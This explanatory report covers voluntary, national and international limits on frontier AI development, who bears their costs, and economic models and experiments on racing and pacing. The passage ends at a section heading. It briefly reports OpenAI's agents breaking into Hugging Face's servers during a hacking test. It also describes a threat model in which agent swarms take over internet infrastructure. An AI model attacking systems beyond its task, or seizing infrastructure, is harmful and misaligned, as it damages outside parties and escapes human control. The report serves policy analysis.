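# Voluntary, government-imposed and enforceable industrywide limits on AI development: who bears the cost and how competition changes

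## What are the three kinds of limit on AI development?

A limit on AI development is a rule or promise that slows, caps or sets conditions on the training, internal use or release of more capable AI models. Limits come from three sources. A company can adopt one voluntarily, alone or with its rivals. A government can impose one by law on the developers within its jurisdiction. Several governments can also agree on one that covers every leading developer in the world, with compliance checks and penalties for breach, though no such agreement exists yet. The source of a limit largely determines who loses from it, because a company that slows down while its rivals keep going loses customers and competitive position that it would keep if everyone slowed down together.

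The limits concern a few companies, called frontier developers, that train models at or near the most capable level yet reached. In 2026 the American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training requires compute (chips, data centres and electricity). Developers are racing when they build at whatever speed competition rewards, with no agreed limit. Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly than is possible, without stopping.

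In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the whole industry to pace itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, during a test of hacking skill in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei thinks calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian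 states.

### What a limit can restrict

Proposals so far aim at four things: training compute, the rate of capability gain, the use of AI to build AI, and release.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed using compute only to decide which models must be tested. Any model above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside testing for cyberattack, bioweapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block an unsafe release, according to the blogger ypyl's summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). A stricter rule would forbid training runs above a certain size, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers to hold back models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety.

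Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on AI capability in November 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes common thresholds, based partly on perplexity, that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better prediction. Developers would therefore agree not to go below a certain score for now, and a series of such limits would set the rate of progress. Pachocki did not give a starting number.

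Anthropic already restricts its use of AI to build AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a new model that advances the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days after training, with an exception for safety research. It also reports that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, doubts that research will slow but allows that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that only withholds release can still use the model internally, including to build the next one, so its customers wait while companies keep competing to develop better models.

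### Who wrote it, whom it covers and what happens to a violator

There are two kinds of voluntary limit, which work differently. Unilateral restraint is a limit that one company adopts for itself, whatever its rivals do. A joint pledge is a commitment shared by several companies, with no legal penalty for breaking it. A national rule is a limit that one jurisdiction (a country, a US state or the European Union) sets in law and enforces. An enforceable industrywide limit covers every frontier developer in every country.

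| Kind of limit | Who writes it | Whom it covers | What happens to a violator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary: unilateral restraint | One company | That company | No legal penalty; perhaps lost trust | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Voluntary: joint pledge | Several companies | Those that sign | No legal penalty; perhaps pressure from the others | Pachocki's common thresholds (proposed) |
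| Government-imposed: national rule | A legislature or agency | Developers under that law | Whatever the law provides, such as a fine or a blocked release | A 60-to-90-day wait in US law (proposed) |
| Enforceable industrywide limit | Governments jointly | Every frontier developer | Agreed penalties, after checks on compliance | None in force |

The two waiting periods in the table restrict the same activity. Anthropic's lasts 14 days, and Diario TI reports that Amodei presents his company's voluntary measures as experiments, with no permanent commitment. The waiting period he wants from Congress would last 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long, and a qualified agency could extend it. It would also bind his competitors, which fits the idea that a company will accept a longer wait when its rivals have to wait too.

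The categories overlap. A national law is industrywide within its own country. A US statute could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and so cover each company's nearest rivals, while leaving a developer in China free to continue. A treaty would work largely through national laws, because each government that signed it would have to make its own companies comply.

Government and companies also often shape the same limit. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the frontier developers to coordinate their pace among themselves, which is closer to a joint pledge than to the binding rules these lawmakers write. California's SB 53, one of the state safety laws, lets developers draft their own safety frameworks, so each company writes much of what it has to live up to. The blogger thezvi, in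 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for that law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

### The costs, and who can end up bearing them

The most visible cost is compliance work, which includes risk reports, tests, security and staff time. The developer bears it first, then taxpayers where a public agency does the checking, and customers if prices rise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk teams. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. Such costs would burden a small company more than a large one, and Amodei's proposed law would apply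 only to frontier companies.

The cost of delayed revenue falls on a developer's shareholders, employees who hold its stock, and suppliers. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and its revenue from that model will probably come later too. A slowdown can also save money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that developers would welcome general pacing because they could cut their enormous spending on training without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. This argument applies only if the limit also binds competitors.

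The value of a lost lead is harder to estimate. A developer's lead is the time a follower would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's current capability. Amodei estimates, as Freedom Bunker reports, that a few months at most usually separate one US frontier developer from the next, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic's lead shrank by six weeks, it would lose nearly half of a three-month lead, or 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to 12 months. The leading company bears this loss under unilateral restraint, but under a national rule the whole country may bear it, with consequences for its economy and military. Followers gain, and those that benefit from the safety of others' restraint without restraining themselves are free-riding. Economists call it leakage when the restricted activity, or the market it served, moves to places the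 limit does not reach.

When AI's benefits are delayed, customers lose out, and so do people who may never have heard of the companies. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and Khan include new cures and abundant robotic labour among the gains that a slowdown might postpone. A patient waits just as long for a treatment whether a company's promise or a treaty caused the delay, unless another developer supplies it in the meantime.

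Limits that are too weak or too narrow also leave shared risk, which is harm from one developer's speed that falls on its rivals and outsiders as well as itself. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents that is more capable but no better behaved could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. If he is right, most of the damage would fall on people with no stake in any AI company, and one developer's restraint would remove only that developer's share of the danger.

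### Where Amodei's three steps fall

Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said his company would do the same. Amodei also wants governments to require the practice, which would make it a national rule. It is an unusual kind of limit because the outside evaluators do not slow any training run. They mainly let others check whether a developer or country is keeping to a limit. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, have had such access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Thezvi doubts that the access is as full as the companies promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

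Coordination among companies in democracies falls under two rows of the table. Because legislation is slow, Amodei wants companies to set standards together straight away, which would be a joint pledge. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he also calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. That would be a national rule. Even the joint pledge may need a government waiver from antitrust law (competition law outside the United States), which prohibits agreements and conduct that harm competition.

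Coordination with authoritarian states, above all China, comes closest to an enforceable industrywide limit, but much of what Amodei would try first is narrower. For example, a ban on AI help with biological weapons would restrict one use of AI and barely slow development. A mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement would count as an enforceable industrywide limit if both sides could verify it and punish breaches.

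He also wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which don't fit the table well. They are American law, enforced against sellers and smugglers, but they are meant to hold back developers in China, which never agreed to them.

By November, Amodei had moved most of the plan towards national law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing more generally.

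### Who should write the rules

In a June statement, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms", and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI (MLex, *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards*, 2026). It wanted a federal framework that built on state laws and gave the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. By September OpenAI was asking for mandatory national regulation based on capability. That same month Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026), so the company was backing both a national rule and unilateral restraint.

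Critics usually accuse developers that ask for rules of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI says that Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, which contained none of the strong measures in Amodei's essays. This lobbying record is better evidence than motive alone, though it covers only one bill.

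Employees of AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan among the signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,200. The statement, as reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", meaning the speed-up the signatories expect once AI does AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each would lose by holding back alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make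 a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Among the objections collected in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves, while a former Microsoft executive took the opposite line, replying that the signatories' own companies "could just stop".

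## Why does it matter how many developers a limit binds?

A limit slows only the developers it binds, and the rest can gain at their expense. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, states the difficulty: "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." The same is true of countries.

The danger of racing matters as well as the number of developers, because a developer that fears the consequences enough may slow down regardless of what its rivals do.

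### An invented example with three developers

In this example with invented numbers, developers A and B are in one country and C is in another. Each starts with 10. A developer that slows down loses 1 from the delay. Each developer that keeps racing takes 2 from every developer that has slowed, because customers prefer its better models. Each racing developer also causes a shared loss of 2 to all three developers, through accidents and misuse that a slower pace would have prevented.

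The table shows what A, B and C end up with, in that order. The last column repeats the calculation with a shared loss of 1.

| Who slows down | Shared loss of 2 | Shared loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 7 |
| A alone (unilateral restraint) | 1, 8, 8 | 3, 10, 10 |
| A and B (national rule) | 5, 5, 12 | 6, 6, 13 |
| A, B and C (enforceable industrywide limit) | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 |

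With a shared loss of 2, a race leaves each developer with 4. If A slows alone, it loses 1 to the delay, 4 to its two rivals and 4 to the shared loss, which leaves it with 1. B and C each double their payoff to 8. A's restraint makes the industry safer, but only its rivals end up better off.

A national rule that slows A and B leaves them with 5 each, slightly more than they had in the race. C gets 12, because it takes customers from both and suffers only the shared loss that it causes itself. When C slows too, each developer has 9.

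Each developer gets 9 if all three slow down and 4 if all three race, yet none of them will slow down voluntarily. A developer always gets 3 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other two do. Racing saves it the cost of delay (1) and leaves it 2 better off against each of its two rivals, for a gain of 5, but it loses 2 as its own share of the extra danger. A penalty for racing must therefore exceed 3 to change anyone's behaviour. If the fine were 2, developers would pay it and keep racing. A and B could also pay C to join them, since C loses 3 by joining and each of them gains 4.

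With a shared loss of 1, A and B are now worse off under the national rule than in the race. They each get 6 instead of 7, while C gets 13. A and B would have good commercial reasons to lobby against a national rule and to support one that also bound C. A developer now gains 4 more by racing than by slowing, so the penalty has to be larger even though the danger is smaller.

If the other numbers stay the same, the size of the shared loss from racing determines whether a limit benefits the developers it binds. A limit on all three benefits them once the loss exceeds one third. A national rule benefits A and B only if the loss exceeds 1.5, and slowing alone benefits A only if it exceeds 5. A limit that binds more developers can therefore win their support at a much lower level of danger.

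The example covers only the developers. People outside the industry also suffer from accidents and would want a limit at lower levels of danger than the companies would, although some would lose by waiting longer for useful products.

Formal models of this problem go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be very powerful, so each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Less intuitively, the danger also grows when the teams know more about each other.

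### Gan's model of racing and a common rule

The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a limit on one developer achieves compared with a limit on all of them. It models three developers during what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable, and keeps to it throughout. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. Compute doubles every six months regardless of what the developers choose.

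In the model, danger has two sources. Using a powerful AI system adds some risk every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both, and its results accumulate. A year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. A developer that slows down reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. Delay therefore reduces the overall danger only if the added knowledge lowers it by more than the extra months raise it.

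Gan adds the monthly risks into a total he calls cumulative hazard. For example, a risk of 1 percent a month for a year gives a total of 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. He defines V, the value of a month, as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces this total, so a V of 1 percent means that a month's delay lowers it by 0.01.

In Gan's model, each developer wants to survive, to finish early and to win a prize, which represents commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the main version, a developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

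His condition for how fast the developers race uses four quantities. N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much more a developer values money now than money next month. The Greek letter κ (kappa) measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. The letter π here means the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. The reasoning has three steps:

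1. Finishing a month earlier adds V/N to the industry's cumulative hazard, because each developer contributes only one Nth of the total danger.
2. Finishing a month earlier is worth r to the developer in earlier income, plus κ(N−1)π/N in better odds of winning the prize.
3. The developer keeps speeding up until the added danger equals the gain. Setting the two equal and multiplying by N gives V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

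A common rule, which sets the same research share for every developer, changes both sides of this calculation. All the developers finish together and one of them gets the prize whatever the pace, so finishing earlier is worth only r. The calculation also includes all the added danger, instead of one developer's share of it. The condition becomes V = r.

Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half. The term Nr is then 0.75 percent and the prize term is 7.5 percent. They add up to about 8.3 percent, so a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. This is 33 times the reduction of 0.0025 that is enough under the common rule.

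| Gan's scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

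The common rule with no limit on delay is close to a halt. Research's share of all compute falls from half to less than a thousandth. The takeoff period ends after 69 months only because compute keeps doubling, and by then the developers would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start. In practice, companies that could hardly use new chips for research might buy fewer of them, which would prolong the period further. The version with at most 12 months' delay is closer to what people usually mean by pacing, and it still leaves a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

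More rivals make each developer race harder, because each has more competitors to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger. The figures for two, four and five developers depend on Gan's assumption that the industry's total danger at any given research share stays the same as developers are added, which makes each one's research less dangerous. He also tries keeping each developer's research equally dangerous regardless of how many there are. Developers may then do less research when they face more rivals, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates.

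### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan next supposes that one of the three developers adopts the common rule's limit of 0.06 percent on its own. The other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds all three. On Gan's figures, the probability would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the other two had not cut their research, so most of the reduction comes from the restricted developer's own cut in research.

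Milder restraint gives similar proportions. If one developer limits research to 10 percent of its compute, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if the same cap applies to all three. One developer acting alone therefore achieves 30 percent of the reduction that the common rule would.

When one developer slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and speed up if the prize is small. In the main version of Gan's model, the prize is exactly at the threshold between these cases, so rivals do neither. His result that rivals cut research to 35 percent therefore applies when a developer slows drastically, and may not hold for a modest slowdown.

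All three developers in the model are domestic, so it compares a limit on one with a limit on all three. It has no equivalent of the national rule in the invented example, which does not bind C. His common rule would match a national rule only if foreign developers were too far behind to matter. He leaves the interaction between countries to a separate paper.

Gan also asks whether the prize or the shared risk does more to make developers race. If he first removes the prize's reward for speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the danger from its own research, removing the reward for speed accounts for just 39 percent of the difference. The order matters because the two forces amplify each other, since a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger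 it causes has more reason to chase the prize.

### How far to trust the numbers

The model's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months, the 75 percent probability and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the competition for the prize would have to be for developers to put in half, and what would follow from a common rule, but it isn't evidence that competition causes them to do so.

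Gan repeats the main calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, based on a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The common rule now allows 0.72 percent of compute for research, and the takeoff period is still very slow, at about 48 months by Gan's formula. The rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 percent, a fall of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main version. To accept another month's delay, a racing developer requires 6.9 times as much benefit as the common rule does, down from 33 times.

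Below a full-speed probability of about 12 percent, the model no longer works as designed. Impatience and the shared risk are then enough to push developers past 50 percent research, even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these estimates cover more than the danger of a full-speed takeoff. Someone who accepts the low estimates can't use his figures for the benefit of a common rule, but in his model racing developers would still go faster than they would choose to together.

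Gan's model also leaves out customers' benefits and the public's losses from a catastrophe, so its common rule is the one that best suits the developers as a group. He assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. He applies the model to the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026, and to a world in which developers publish every finding immediately, but both applications rest on the same assumptions.

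### When rivals might slow down without a rule

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and keep it, so none can punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for slowing down. Real companies can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any moment, and find that under some conditions they limit their own speed purely out of self-interest, without government involvement.

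In their model, safety improves at a steady speed, g, which is slower than a company's top speed of AI development. At any given time, there is no risk of disaster if the more advanced company's capability is at or below a safety threshold. Above the threshold, the risk depends on how far ahead of safety that company has gone, and it persists during a pause until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α (alpha) and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β (beta).

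In this model, pacing means advancing at speed g, exactly as fast as safety does. If one company is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it. When they are level at the safety threshold, both pace.

Whether this arrangement holds depends on a measure that Fudenberg and Koh call effective hazard. Risk rises as a race goes on, so they convert it into the constant level of risk that would make racing equally valuable. They set the maximum development speed at 1, and find three regions:

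- Below (1−g)(α−β), the companies race. Racing together instead of pacing together makes their profits grow faster by this amount, which is more than enough to compensate them for the risk. Either company can secure at least the value of a joint race by racing on its own, so permanent pacing from a level start can't last.
- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, the companies may race or pace. Both would be better off pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race regardless does best by racing too.
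- Above (1−g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not. A company would lose profit growth of (1−g)α by slowing while its rival raced, and the risk is now high enough to make that loss worth accepting, at least for a while.

In one numerical example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. Effective hazard is 0.9, between the two boundaries, so either outcome is possible. For every unit of initial profit, two level companies earn a discounted 0.40 over time if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. If the rival intends to race whatever happens, a leader that slows until the rival catches up earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but it makes slowing irrational. The outcome here depends on what each company expects of the other, and a credible promise could be enough to move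 both from racing to pacing.

The invented example has no such middle region. Each developer moves once and nobody can respond, so a developer always gains by racing until the shared loss exceeds 5. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can cooperate at lower levels of danger because they can threaten to resume the race. Two companies that both start at the safety threshold could agree to pace for as long as both comply, and to race forever after any breach. The prospect of losing all the later benefits of pacing then deters each from cheating.

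Faster progress in safety, higher risk and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain in the model, but starting late makes it harder. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader may prefer to keep racing, because it would otherwise lose growth and remain exposed to disaster during a long wait for safety to catch up. This is a reason to agree on pacing early, before the gap becomes too wide.

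In the paper's low-risk region, both companies do better by racing, so they would have no reason to agree on a slower pace even if they trusted each other completely. The only disaster losses they consider are their own lost profits. A risk too small to worry shareholders could still be unacceptable to the public, and then only an outside authority would have a reason to impose a limit.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

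The results so far assume that each company can see how capable its rival's models are. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival.

A company can now race in secret until its first faster model comes out. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, the company can build a hidden lead equal to three months of full-speed development. Its rival can start racing when it finds out, but both then develop at the same speed, so the company that cheated keeps its lead. The threat that a rival will race too is therefore weaker at keeping companies to the agreed pace, because it takes effect too late.

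Whatever the delay, pacing fails at low risk and can survive at high risk. At risk levels in between, it collapses if the delay exceeds a certain maximum. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies could benefit from letting outsiders, such as METR's embedded evaluators, track their internal progress. In their model, an evaluator who shortens the delay can help preserve an agreement without directly slowing any company.

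This conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The findings probably differ because each team in the 2013 model, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, makes one decision that it can't revise. Learning about a rival may tempt a team to take more risk, but the team can't use what it learns to respond to cheating later. Companies that interact repeatedly can use the same information to enforce restraint. Transparency is therefore most useful when companies have agreed on a pace and can act on what they learn.

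### What separates the two models

| Assumption | Gan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | Three in the main version | Two |
| Choice of speed | One fixed research share | A new choice at any moment |
| Source of danger | Every developer's research | The leader's distance above the safety threshold |
| Reward | A business and a possible prize at the end | Profits throughout |
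| Safety progress | Accumulates with each developer's safety research | Advances at a fixed speed outside the companies' control |

Developers' ability to respond to each other matters most. In Gan's model, each developer knows that its rival will keep the same research share whatever it does, so racing doesn't put future cooperation at risk. He acknowledges that letting developers adjust to each other's progress could change his results. Fudenberg and Koh assume almost the opposite in the main version of their model, where each company sees every change in its rival's speed and can respond at once. Frontier developers are somewhere in between. They react quickly to each other's announcements, as when Altman matched Amodei's commitment on evaluators, but they can't see most of what happens inside a rival's data centres.

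How much danger one company can remove also depends on which developers create it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader creates risk, so a leader that slows to the pace of safety progress removes all of it until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, each of three developers creates a third of the danger, so one developer can remove only its own third, plus whatever its rivals remove in response. Gan's assumption fits accidents that could happen at any developer. A threshold that depends only on the most capable model fits dangers that first appear at the frontier, though a second company soon reaches the same level.

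Fudenberg and Koh's result may also be harder to reproduce with more than two companies. Five American developers and their Chinese competitors would each have to watch all the others, and any one of them could end the arrangement by continuing to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, which has two main players, though each government would first have to control its own developers.

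Both papers assume that all developers hold the same view of the danger. If Anthropic believes the risk is high and a rival believes it is low, Anthropic could be willing to pace its development while its rival sees no reason to, even with full transparency. Persuasion or a penalty would then have to settle the disagreement. A joint pledge has a reasonable chance of lasting between companies that share a serious fear and can observe each other, but a company that isn't afraid is unlikely to keep one without a penalty.

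### How people behaved in an experimental race

Models assume that companies calculate correctly, but real decision-makers may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The study recruited 471 people through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. The main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

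Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

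A player who won the race after choosing Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A player who lost the race did not face this risk and kept the earnings from each round.

When the maximum risk was high, two players would earn far more if both played safe than if both played unsafe. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn an average of 6.8 units each if the maximum risk was 90 percent, and 61.2 if it was 10 percent. In the 10 percent case, the players had no shared interest in slowing down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk region.

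Participants still chose Unsafe most of the time:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent. The data didn't support this. The standardised difference was practically zero (Cohen's d of −0.03, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). Players at 10 percent chose Unsafe more often than those at 60 or 90 percent, with differences of 0.34 and 0.32, but the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the earlier results. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe, and the data didn't support that either.

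They then looked for other explanations and found that players responded to their rivals' choices. When a player had just chosen Safe and was roughly level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, this effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

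The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result only just reached statistical significance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out each player's first choice of the game. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that falling behind makes people reckless, though it may well do so.

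How developers respond to a rival's behaviour is more relevant to the economic models. If developers speed up when a rival does, a single company that refuses to slow down can draw the rest back into a race. The same tendency could support pacing, since the threat to race after a breach works only if companies would carry it out.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about limits on development. Every player had exactly one rival and nobody imposed a rule, so it can't show how behaviour changes when a limit covers more competitors. Players competed for a prize, and an Unsafe choice put only their own winnings at risk, so the experiment also can't show how people behave when risk is shared. Participants who could earn a bonus of at most £5 may also behave differently from executives who have billions of dollars at stake and answer to boards, employees and regulators.

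A follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), varied the number of competitors in the same kind of race from two to five, but tested seven AI models instead of people. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across the models. Some models could recall the rules well but had trouble tracking the state of the race or calculating their expected payoff, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices. These results are weak evidence of how companies would behave, so the claim that more rivals produce a faster race still rests mainly on theory.

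## What does a company lose by slowing down alone?

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, income and its lead. On Gan's figures, it gets only 27 percent of the safety that the same limit would bring if it bound all three developers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training, which allows a first comparison between models like Gan's and what happens to real companies. Well before then, both companies had put in writing how far their caution would depend on their rivals.

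### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required tighter security and stronger protection against misuse for models with more dangerous abilities. If its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to its announcement. The policy made little allowance for competitors' behaviour. Anthropic could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on the verge of causing a global catastrophe.

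Later versions widened this exception. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to admit how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic replaced the old rule with published goals, called "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", that it grades itself against.

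Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer when one company pauses and the others keep moving fast. Anthropic made the same argument in June when it called for a coordinated way to slow down. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

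A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates this reasoning with hypothetical numbers. If fast development has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic does it, but only a 60 percent chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. But every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them slows down.

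Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the competition they now give as their reason for not slowing down alone. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he says the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

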